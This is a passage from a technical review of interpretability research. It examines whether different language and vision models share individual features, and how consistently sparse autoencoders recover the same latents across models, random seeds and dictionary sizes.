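The agreement also involves only a small part of each model. Herbst and colleagues reduced the language models' activations on the Wikipedia captions from 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, depending on the model, to about 100 principal components, and the agreement with vision models hardly changed. Two models could therefore differ in nearly all their remaining dimensions with little effect on the score, but a catalogue of a model's features would have to cover those dimensions too.

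## Do different networks share individual features?

The scores that researchers used to compare vision and language models cannot show whether two networks share a particular feature. A more direct test is to take a single unit of one network, such as a neuron or an SAE latent, and look for a unit in another network that responds to the same inputs.

### Matching neurons

Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2015, pairing neurons across image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues searched a collection of vision models for units common to all of them, and called the matches "Rosetta Neurons".

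Neurons in language models match far less often. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had close counterparts in the other models. Superposition may explain this, because two networks can mix the same features differently across their neurons. Real language models probably do not meet the conditions of the neuron-matching theorem in *Contravariance Theory*, so the low figure does not contradict it.

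Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared SAE latents instead of neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), they trained SAEs on two one-layer language models and found latents in one that fired on the same tokens as latents in the other. Later studies applied their method to larger models.

### Matching latents by correlation

To match latents, a researcher runs the same text through both models and records how strongly every latent fires on every token. For each latent in model A, the researcher then computes its correlation with every latent in model B and keeps the highest. In this invented example, model A has a latent for French words, and model B has three candidate matches.

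| Token | A's latent | B's latent 1 | B's latent 2 | B's latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| le | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| chat | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| est | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| noir | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with A's latent** | | 0.98 | 0.51 | −0.11 |

Latent 1 is the best match. It fires about twice as strongly as A's latent, but correlation doesn't depend on scale. Latent 2 fires on exactly the same tokens, but its correlation is only 0.51 because it responds most to the words that A's latent responds to least. A middling correlation can therefore mean that two latents respond to the same subject but weight the examples differently. The procedure doesn't compare the latents' directions, which lie in different spaces.

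### A Transformer and a Mamba model

Matching by correlation works for any two models that split text into the same tokens, even if their designs differ. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba models have no attention heads, which Transformers use to look back at earlier tokens. Instead, they keep a running summary of the text, called the state, and update it at every token. Both models were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and use the same tokenizer.

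Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran a million tokens through both models and, for every Pythia latent, found the most correlated latent anywhere in Mamba. To estimate the highest correlations they could reasonably expect, they repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

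| What differed between the two sets of SAEs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| The SAEs' random seed | 0.81 |
| The language model's random seed | 0.76 |
| The language model's architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with retraining the same architecture. Most of the gap from a perfect 1 was already present when both sets of SAEs were trained on the same model, because separate SAEs don't learn exactly the same features. Wang and colleagues also compared Pythia's neurons with their nearest equivalents in Mamba and found almost no similarity. They repeated the study with RWKV, a third type of language model, and got similar but slightly lower scores.

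Simple latents matched much more closely than complex ones, a difference the average does not show. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and pairs with correlations near 1 were typically very simple, firing on a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the complexity of each latent from its ten strongest examples, and found that correlation fell as complexity rose. Latents with more abstract subjects mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those with correlations below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

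The simplest latents also give the least evidence of what a network has learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs trained on Transformers with random weights yield latents about as interpretable as those from trained Transformers, although the latents from random Transformers tend to respond to single tokens. Some of the near-perfect matches between Pythia and Mamba could therefore come from the text itself. Wang and colleagues compared their result with neurons and retrained models, but not with an untrained network. The layers at which latents match are harder to attribute to the text alone. A latent in Pythia's fourth layer usually had its best match around Mamba's eighth, so the two models seem to build up features in a similar order, with Mamba taking twice as many layers.

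### The same circuit in different parts

Two networks could have matching features and still compute with them differently. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared induction circuits, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction circuit predicts "B".

To find it in Mamba, they used path patching. They ran the model on an altered text with a different token in place of B, copied one internal value from that run into a run on the original text, and measured how far the score for B fell. Copying the state of layer 17 from just before the second A lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, compared with at most about 2 for layer 20. They then traced when the information enters the state. Altering the input to the state one token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while altering it at B had no effect.

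| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link B with the A before it | An attention head copies information about A to B's position | A convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, combines A and B one token after B |
| Keep the link | At B's position | In the state |
| Use it at the second A | Another attention head finds the position that follows an A and copies B | The model looks up B in the state |

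Wang and colleagues call Mamba's delay the "off-by-one" motif. They also found it in a second task, but they do not know why it arises. Both models carry out the same algorithm at the level of the three steps. This is weak evidence for universality, because any network that continues such patterns must somehow link each token with the one before it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify how similar the circuits are.

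### Do matched latents form the same pattern?

Correlation shows whether two latents fire together, but not whether one model's latents are arranged like the other's. For example, the latents for "king" and "queen" might lie close together in one model and far apart in the other. To test this, Lan and colleagues matched latents by correlation and built a table of decoder directions for each model, with matched latents in the same row. They then compared the two tables with SVCCA and RSA.

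For matched latents from the middle layers of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 when the same latents were paired at random. RSA was only 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairing. A linear map therefore relates the two models' latent spaces fairly well, but the distances between latents agree only weakly. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of each model never scored significantly above random pairing.

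These scores cover only the minority of latents that passed several filters. Besides the pairs with no keyword in common, Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which a latent's strongest examples included punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding. They also removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and cases where several latents had the same partner. They usually kept about 20% of the pairs. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, they kept 4,796 of a possible 32,768 pairs.

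They dropped the punctuation latents to avoid false matches. A latent that fires on "!" in "I am BOB!" may represent names, while one that fires on "!" in "that cat ate!" may represent food. But the filter also raises the score. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same tiny language model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. The filter may remove bad matches, as they suggest, or latents that have no counterpart. Either way, the high scores apply only to the latents that were easiest to match.

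The comparison with random pairs cannot rule out that both dictionaries only reflect the statistics of the same text. To test this, Lan and colleagues compared an SAE trained on Pythia-70m with one trained on a copy of the model that had random weights except for its word embeddings. On average, only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and the similarity scores were very low.

The 1% survival rate should be judged against 2–4% rather than the usual 20%, because the SAEs in this test were trained on only 100 million tokens, versus about 8 billion for the public SAEs in the main Pythia experiment. When Lan and colleagues compared other SAEs trained on 100 million tokens, only about 2–4% of pairs survived even though both networks were trained. The low similarity scores are still good evidence that a random network does not produce the same arrangement, but with SAEs of this quality the test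 is weaker than the comparison with 20% suggests.

Lan and colleagues also used lists of words to group latents by subject. For the same two Pythia layers, SVCCA was 0.59 for 228 latents about time and 0.83 for 24 about emotions, compared with 0.05 and 0.15 for random pairs. The most common word among the "emotion" latents was "free", which often doesn't refer to an emotion. The random score rises as the groups shrink, so scores for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. In the Gemma models, a group of 21 latents about countries did not pass the test.

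More fundamentally, the method requires both models to use the same tokenizer. Lan and colleagues compared only models from the same family, such as two Pythias or two Gemmas. They tried matching latents by meaning instead, but the results were inconsistent. They claim that language models learn "weakly universal" features, which SAEs capture inconsistently, but not that models converge on one set of features.

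### One dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train one dictionary on several models at once, so that nobody has to match latents afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for this in 2024. For activations $x_m$ from models $m=1,2,\dots$, it computes

$$f=\sigma\Big(\sum_m W^{enc}_m x_m+b\Big),\qquad \hat{x}_m=W^{dec}_m f+b_m .$$

Latent $i$ has a single activation $f_i$ shared by all the models and a separate direction in each model $m$, which is column $i$ of $W^{dec}_m$. Researchers mostly use crosscoders for "model diffing", which compares a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. If a latent's decoder column is almost zero in one of the two models, they treat the latent as exclusive to the other.

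Researchers working on vision and multimodal models developed two related methods. In the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) of Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), a model chosen at random for each batch encodes the data, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's activations from the resulting code. SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, 2026) gives every model its own encoder and decoder, adds up each latent's activations across the models, and keeps the same latents, those with the highest totals, in every model.

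Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended this approach to language models with different tokenizers. They wanted to train and label a single dictionary instead of starting again for each model. They used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from different developers and have between one and two billion parameters each. The shared dictionary has 32,768 latents and uses activations from about 85% of the way through each model.

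1. **Align the text.** One tokenizer may turn "1989" into a single token and another into "198" and "9". The program extends each model's window until all four contain the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each window. In 93% of cases a single token per model was enough.
2. **Encode.** Each model's own encoder turns its activation into a list $a_m$ of 32,768 numbers, one per latent, with negative values set to zero.
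3. **Choose the latents.** The program divides each list by its length, adds the lists up, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals, $\text{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m a_m/\|a_m\|\right)$. All four models use these latents, but each keeps its own activation strengths.
4. **Let one model choose alone.** In half of the training steps, a single randomly chosen model picks the 128 latents for everyone. Without this, the dictionary would work poorly when a user later runs only one model.
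5. **Decode.** Each model's decoder reconstructs its activation from the model's own latents. It must also do so from each other model's latents, after rescaling. The training loss adds up both kinds of error.

The division in the third step is necessary because typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand across the four models. Without it, Gemma contributed 93% of the total and effectively determined which latents were selected for the other models.

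Each latent therefore has four directions, one in each model's space. Three of the spaces have 2,048 dimensions and Gemma's has 1,152, so the four directions cannot all be the same. The models share only the numbering of the latents, so latent 8319, for example, should fire on the word "free" in all four.

### What SharedSAE achieved

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with SAEs trained separately on each model (dedicated SAEs) and with the earlier shared dictionaries. The table's first column of numbers is the share of activation variance that the reconstruction explains, averaged over the four models. The second is the correlation of each latent's activations between pairs of models when latents are selected separately for each model. For the dedicated SAEs, it is the correlation between each latent and its best match, found afterwards.

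| Method | Variance explained | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.79 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.00 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | — |

SharedSAE retained 96.6% of the variance that the dedicated SAEs explained, and its correlation was 1.8 times as high as theirs. Ognev and colleagues also replaced a model's activations with SharedSAE's reconstruction. By one measure, this affected next-word prediction about as little as using a dedicated SAE's reconstruction did. By a second measure, which compares the full distribution of predictions, the predictions were about 20% further from the original model's than with a dedicated SAE.

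The models in USAE and SPARC may have features in common despite the zeros. In SPARC, when latents were selected separately for each model, Gemma used only 7,719 and OLMo used 31,097. Correlations were about 0.75 on the latents Gemma used, but the median over all pairs of models falls to zero because rarely used latents outnumber them.

The ratio of 1.8 measures an advantage of the training method, since SharedSAE's training rewarded agreement and the dedicated SAEs' did not. The apparent number of shared features also depends heavily on the tool, since the same four networks scored 0.43 with one method and 0.79 with another. Results from the same method can also vary between networks. Separately trained SAEs had an average best correlation of 0.74 in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, but Wang and colleagues searched all the layers, including early ones full of simple latents, and the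 two models shared a tokenizer and training data. None of these figures measures the share of features that language models have in common.

Ognev and colleagues mention the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the linear representation hypothesis as possible explanations, but do not rely on them. They claim to show only that researchers can learn a shared dictionary for the models they tested. Those models are small, the text was English, and most results come from one depth.

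### Do shared latents have the same meaning and effect?

Shared activations help an analyst only if a label written for one model also fits the others. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, had a language model write a label for each, and scored how clearly the label distinguished text on which the latent fired. Only 10.6% of label-model pairs reached their clarity threshold, compared with 4–10% for the dedicated SAEs. Labels that reached it in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four. So clear labels do transfer, but most latents in either kind of dictionary had no clear label.

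The researchers also picked 90 latents that looked promising and, for each one, wrote a separate label from each model's strongest examples. The four labels described the same concept for 88 of the latents. Because the researchers had chosen these latents partly for their high correlation between models, the result is weak evidence about typical latents.

The latents' effects agreed much less. Ognev and colleagues added each latent's direction to the activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This is a lower bound, since the same concept can appear as different words. For example, a latent for geological layers raised the score of "sedimentary" in Gemma and of its Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Strengthening a latent for a broad topic usually moved the text of several or all of the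 models towards that topic, but strengthening a latent for a single token, such as the name of a month, had no such effect in any model.

### Can joint training manufacture agreement?

SharedSAE's training rewards the models for using the same latents at similar strengths, so the training itself could produce the agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 2025 warning by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that some measures of sharing reflect the method's own pressure towards alignment. When all the models must use the same latents, those latents fire together by construction, so a high correlation can be misleading. In SPARC, the median correlation was 0.94 when latents were selected jointly for all the models and zero when they were selected separately for each.

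For SharedSAE, the same change lowered the median only from 0.90 to 0.79. When each model selected its own 128 latents, all four had an average of 59 in common, compared with about three expected by chance. The agreement is therefore not limited to joint selection, although each model's encoder had still learned from joint selections.

Ognev and colleagues therefore trained a version without the reward for reconstructing one model from another's latents. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of a latent's 50 strongest examples that all four models shared fell from 20 to 10. These values differ from those above because the test used an earlier training setup. The reward produced part of the agreement, but not most of it. Training still pushed the models toward agreement in this version, because they continued to share their choice of latents.

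Held-out models provide a better control. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three of the models and froze it. They then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth, which therefore had to use latents learned without it. This worked for each of the four models. On average, the frozen dictionary explained 98% as much of the held-out model's variance as a dedicated SAE did, and the model's median correlation with the others was 0.785, the same as with joint training. The frozen dictionary did as well as a dedicated SAE on Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from an unrelated developer, and came within 3% of one on Qwen3.5-2B, although three-quarters of that model's blocks use a different kind of attention.

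These results show that the dictionary is not just an accommodation among the models that trained it. They do not show that the models use the same directions as their units. Suppose that network B's activations are a fixed linear map of network A's, $y=Rx$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix. Take any dictionary at all for A, with encoder $W^{enc}$ and decoder $W^{dec}$. An encoder $W^{enc}R^{-1}$ and a decoder $RW^{dec}$ then give B exactly the same latent activations:

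$$W^{enc}R^{-1}y=W^{enc}x,\qquad RW^{dec}f=R\hat{x}.$$

Every latent would match perfectly, whether it corresponded to a real unit of the networks or to an arbitrary mixture, so a shared space is enough to produce matching latents.

Ognev and colleagues' comparisons suggest that an approximate linear relation accounts for much of the agreement. They fitted a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen's and applied Qwen's encoder to the result, without training a new encoder for Gemma. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.785 for the trained encoder. But the linear map was much worse at reconstructing Gemma's activations. It reached 69% of the dedicated SAE's result, while the trained encoder reached 98%.

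In another test, the shared latents explained more variance than linear maps between the raw activations for every pair of models, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.61. But the test used the target model to help choose the latents, and it rescaled them with information from the target that the linear maps did not have. The higher score is therefore not clear evidence that the models share more than a linear space.

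A comparison of the latents' directions does not depend on how the models select latents. Among the latents that all four models used, RSA between the decoder directions was 0.31, compared with zero after shuffling. The distances between latents agree across models more than expected by chance, but weakly, as in the Gemma models that Lan and colleagues compared.

### What a shared dictionary can hide

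Joint training may also remove real differences. Suppose two models can keep only one latent for a token. A latent they share scores 0.5 in each, for a total of 1.0, and a latent that only model B uses scores 0.8. B's own latent would be selected based on B's scores alone, but the shared latent has the higher combined score. If this happens often, B's latent gets little training. SharedSAE reduces the risk by using each model's scores alone to select latents in one-eighth of the training steps, though the other three models must still use the latents selected in those steps.

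Crosscoders can also produce the opposite error, making a shared concept look specific to one model. Their usual penalty grows with the length of each latent's direction in each model. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in a chat model and 0.3 in the base model it was fine-tuned from, and that the latent's activation is 1. A base-model direction of length $w$ adds $(0.3-w)^2$ in reconstruction error and $\lambda w$ in penalty. The sum is smallest at $w=0.3-\lambda/2$, which reaches zero when $\lambda=0.6$. At that $\lambda$, the chat model's direction would still have length 1.7. An analyst would conclude that fine-tuning had created the concept, when it had only strengthened it.

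In 2025, Minder and colleagues traced false differences of this kind to the sparsity penalty. The same year, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported that the latents crosscoders assign to a single model tend to fire often and to be hard to interpret, which is another reason to doubt that they mark real differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders to models from different families in 2026. To find differences, they reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that a latent for one model doesn't have to compete with shared ones. However, the reserved latents may also pick up concepts that both models have.

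Ognev and colleagues found very few latents specific to one model. Most of those that first appeared to be specific turned out, on a larger sample of text, to be shared or too rare to count. For the 66 remaining candidates, which showed little or no correlation between models, they measured the encoders' responses directly, without keeping only the top 128. Of these, 41 were shared. Only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in one model alone, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

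This control shows that a latent can look exclusive only because it ranked too low in the other models to make the top 128. It cannot detect features that never received a latent. Ognev and colleagues also made artificial models that had the same 512 known concepts, and the shared dictionary recovered them as well as separate SAEs matched afterwards did. The harder case is a mixture in which some concepts are common to all the models and others belong to only one. On the real models, the dedicated SAEs left 17% of the variance unexplained and SharedSAE left 20%. Features that only one model has could be in the unexplained variance.

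## Would the same features appear if the analysis were run again?

Comparing latents across two networks also means comparing two SAEs, each trained from random initial weights. The obvious control is to train two SAEs on the *same* network. If their latents differ, the researcher has not yet shown that the latents belong to the network, and finding a counterpart in a second network is much weaker evidence of convergence. Wang and colleagues included this control when they compared Pythia with Mamba, and even their two sets of SAEs trained on Pythia matched imperfectly.

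Two dictionaries for the same network also share an activation space, so researchers can compare the latents' directions as well as the tokens on which they fire. They usually compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

### Two runs on one network

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent fires, and once with the decoder directions.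 A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For larger SAEs trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

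Many of these "orphan" latents were not noise. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label the latents and scored how well each label predicted where its latent fired. Latents that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but some orphans had good labels too. For example, one orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a quite different label. So whether an analyst finds such a latent depends on the random seed.

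Two later studies used TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ strongest latents for each activation and set the others to zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how likely each latent was to reappear. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) trained three SAEs at each of three values of $k$ on Pythia-70m. To match latents, both studies compared only decoder directions and required a similarity of 0.7.

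| Network | Latents | What counts as stable | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder in one other run | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder in one other run | 30% |
| GPT-2, $k=64$ | 16,384 | A match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Pythia-70m, $k=64$ | 8,192 | A match in both of two other runs | 64% |
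| Pythia-70m, $k=256$ | 8,192 | A match in both of two other runs | 3% |

The matching rules differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the networks. All three studies also used the same data order for every run, which, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, probably makes the runs easier to match. But the matches are not accidental. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, none of its latents reached 0.7 with any latent in the other.

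Larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$ lowered the overlap between runs in Paulo and Belrose's tests, and longer training raised it. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to ten billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never reappear levelled off near 8%.

The unstable latents mattered less for the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and next-word prediction much more. The unstable latents' labels more often described fragments of words, and the stable latents' labels phrases. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know what a layer mostly does, but less so for an auditor, since a feature that matters for safety may be active on very few inputs and contribute little on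 average.

Researchers may be able to identify stable latents without many runs. Lim and colleagues found that the best predictor of stability was how crowded the region around a latent's direction is, measured by the latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, this measure ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. One possible explanation is that crowded regions contain concepts that every run has to represent.

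### Changing the size of the dictionary

Canonical features would also have to be the same for every dictionary size. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the effect on reconstruction. If a latent has no close counterpart in the smaller SAE (every similarity is below 0.7), adding it usually reduces the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE was missing something. Leask and colleagues call such latents novel. If the latent does have a close counterpart, adding it usually increases the error because the stitched SAE now represents the same information twice. The researcher can then replace the counterpart with the new latent.

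Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it fired, error rose by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and not just coarser versions of large ones. The experiment cannot show that a large enough dictionary would be complete, as the error was still falling between the two largest SAEs, from 1.21 to 1.14.

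The other method tests whether the latents of a large SAE are atomic. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on the network's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, and it reconstructed each direction from about four "meta-latents". It split the direction for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

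An SAE always returns a sparse sum, so the decomposition proves little by itself. It explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and the piece for a capital E suggests that some pieces reflect the spelling of the name rather than the concept. The better evidence is that the meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with their nearest equivalents from such an SAE, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Large dictionaries therefore contain many combinations of what small dictionaries represent separately, as well as new latents. A larger SAE is more complete, but it also has more latents that are not atomic.

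### Can researchers make SAEs more consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the pessimism about seeds is premature. They propose that researchers report a consistency score with every SAE, and that consistency is a precondition for asking whether latents are complete or atomic. For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $m$ latents each, the score is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A')=\frac1m\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\ \sum_{(i,j)}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|},$$

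the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing. On one layer of Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored 0.80, where random directions would score about 0.15. Latents that fired most often had an average similarity of 0.96 with their partners, and the rarest had 0.51. The score also tracked meaning. A language model rated the labels of paired latents 8.3 out of 10 for similarity when the directions were close, and below 2 when they were nearly unrelated.

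The score of 0.80 conflicts less with the 42% in Paulo and Belrose's experiment than it may seem to. The 0.80 is an average similarity that includes pairs below 0.7, while the 42% is the share of latents that two runs have in common. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE, so 0.80 is close to the best they could achieve.

The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK SAEs first, above standard SAEs, which penalize the sum of latent activations (an L1 penalty). Paulo and Belrose found standard SAEs more stable even at the same sparsity, and Gerasimov and colleagues agree.

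| SAE on GPT-2 | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| Standard (L1) | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

Standard SAEs were much more stable here, but needed about three times as many active latents to match TopK's reconstruction of the activations. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs contained many latents that rarely fired, which lowered the average. The conflict may therefore come from differences in the scores, settings or networks, and no study has computed both scores on the same SAEs.

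Other researchers have changed the way they build the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had few unstable latents and reconstructed the activations about as well as before. With further training, though, some of its latents drifted towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite earlier methods that tie latents to examples in the data, impose an order on the dictionary, or train on text that the network itself generated. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead regularises the SAE's weights. These remedies address agreement between runs, but a dictionary could be perfectly consistent at one size and still contain "Einstein"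 latents that split into several latents at another.

### When is there something to recover?

Two examples in two dimensions show why every run finds the same directions on some data but not on others. In the first, two independent causes each appear on 10% of inputs. One adds (1, 0) to the activation and the other adds (0.6, 0.8). The table compares an SAE whose two latents lie along these directions with one whose latents lie along the neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

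| Causes present | Share of inputs | Activation | Active latents, along the causes | Active latents, along the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 9% | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 9% | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1% | (1.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | | | **0.20** | **0.29** |

Both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly, but the first does so more sparsely. Any other pair of directions misses at least one cause, so it needs two latents whenever that cause appears alone. Every run that reaches the best solution therefore finds the same two directions.

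In the second example, the activations form a round Gaussian cloud, meaning that the two neurons are independent, with bell-shaped distributions of equal variance. Rotating the cloud by any angle leaves it unchanged. Let $Q$ be a rotation, and rotate all of an SAE's encoder and decoder vectors by $Q$. The rotated SAE has the same latent activations on $Qx$ as the original has on $x$, and its error is the same:

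$$\|Qx-Q\hat{x}\|^2=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 .$$

Since $Qx$ has the same distribution as $x$, the average loss is also the same. An SAE with four latents pointing north, south, east and west is no better than one rotated by 20 degrees, and the random starting weights determine which one training finds.

This example also shows a weakness in the threshold of 0.7. With four directions at right angles in a plane, any direction is within 45 degrees of one of them, a similarity of at least 0.71, so every latent would count as shared even though the directions are arbitrary. Such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, but they could if many latents crowded into a small subspace. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when matched latents fire. Stable latents and their best matches had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best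 matches had 0.03 or less.

Song and colleagues use a theorem that extends the first example to large dictionaries. It applies when every activation is a sum of at most $k$ of a dictionary's directions, and no activation can be written as such a sum in two different ways. Given enough varied examples, any other dictionary that meets these conditions and reconstructs the examples exactly must have the same directions, up to order and scale. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions fails the second condition, because the activation (2.31, 0.95) was the sum of two different pairs of features.

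The guarantee relies on conditions far from those in practice. The proof uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples for $m$ latents with $k$ active, which is 940,800 for 16 latents with three active, and a number with more than 360 digits for 16,384 latents with 64 active. Fewer may be enough, since TopK SAEs recovered a 16-feature dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000 examples, with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. The guarantee also requires exact reconstruction of activations, which real SAEs don't achieve.

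### Does instability count against the network's features or only against the tool?

Canonical features could exist even if one tool fails to find them consistently. Artificial data show this because their true features are known. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The true features had an average similarity of 0.95 with their matched latents, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature and the latents that did so varied between runs. With 80 latents for 800 features, the two figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

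Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones. Because the features exist by construction, these failures are evidence only against the SAEs. The results also show that latents that reappear in every run may leave out most of the features.

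Instability counts against canonical features when the activations themselves don't favor one set of features over another, as with the Gaussian cloud. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but the unstable latents of one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another. To see how this could arise, they built a dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs.

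Even this pattern is not decisive. The 20 features in the plane were real, and Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by grouping the examples on which only one unstable latent was active. They also say their results do not prove that every unstable latent in a real network arises this way.

Latents that change between SAE training runs are evidence against canonical features in a region of activation space only if three conditions hold. The disagreement must persist with better training, other types of SAE and other dictionary sizes. The competing dictionaries must preserve the network's behaviour equally well. Later layers must also not use one set of directions more than the others, because if they do, the network has definite units that can't be identified from the activations alone. The studies of random seeds don't test this last condition, so they show that a single SAE is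 an unreliable inventory of features, but leave open whether a reliable one exists.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, and tested whether each description was good enough to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

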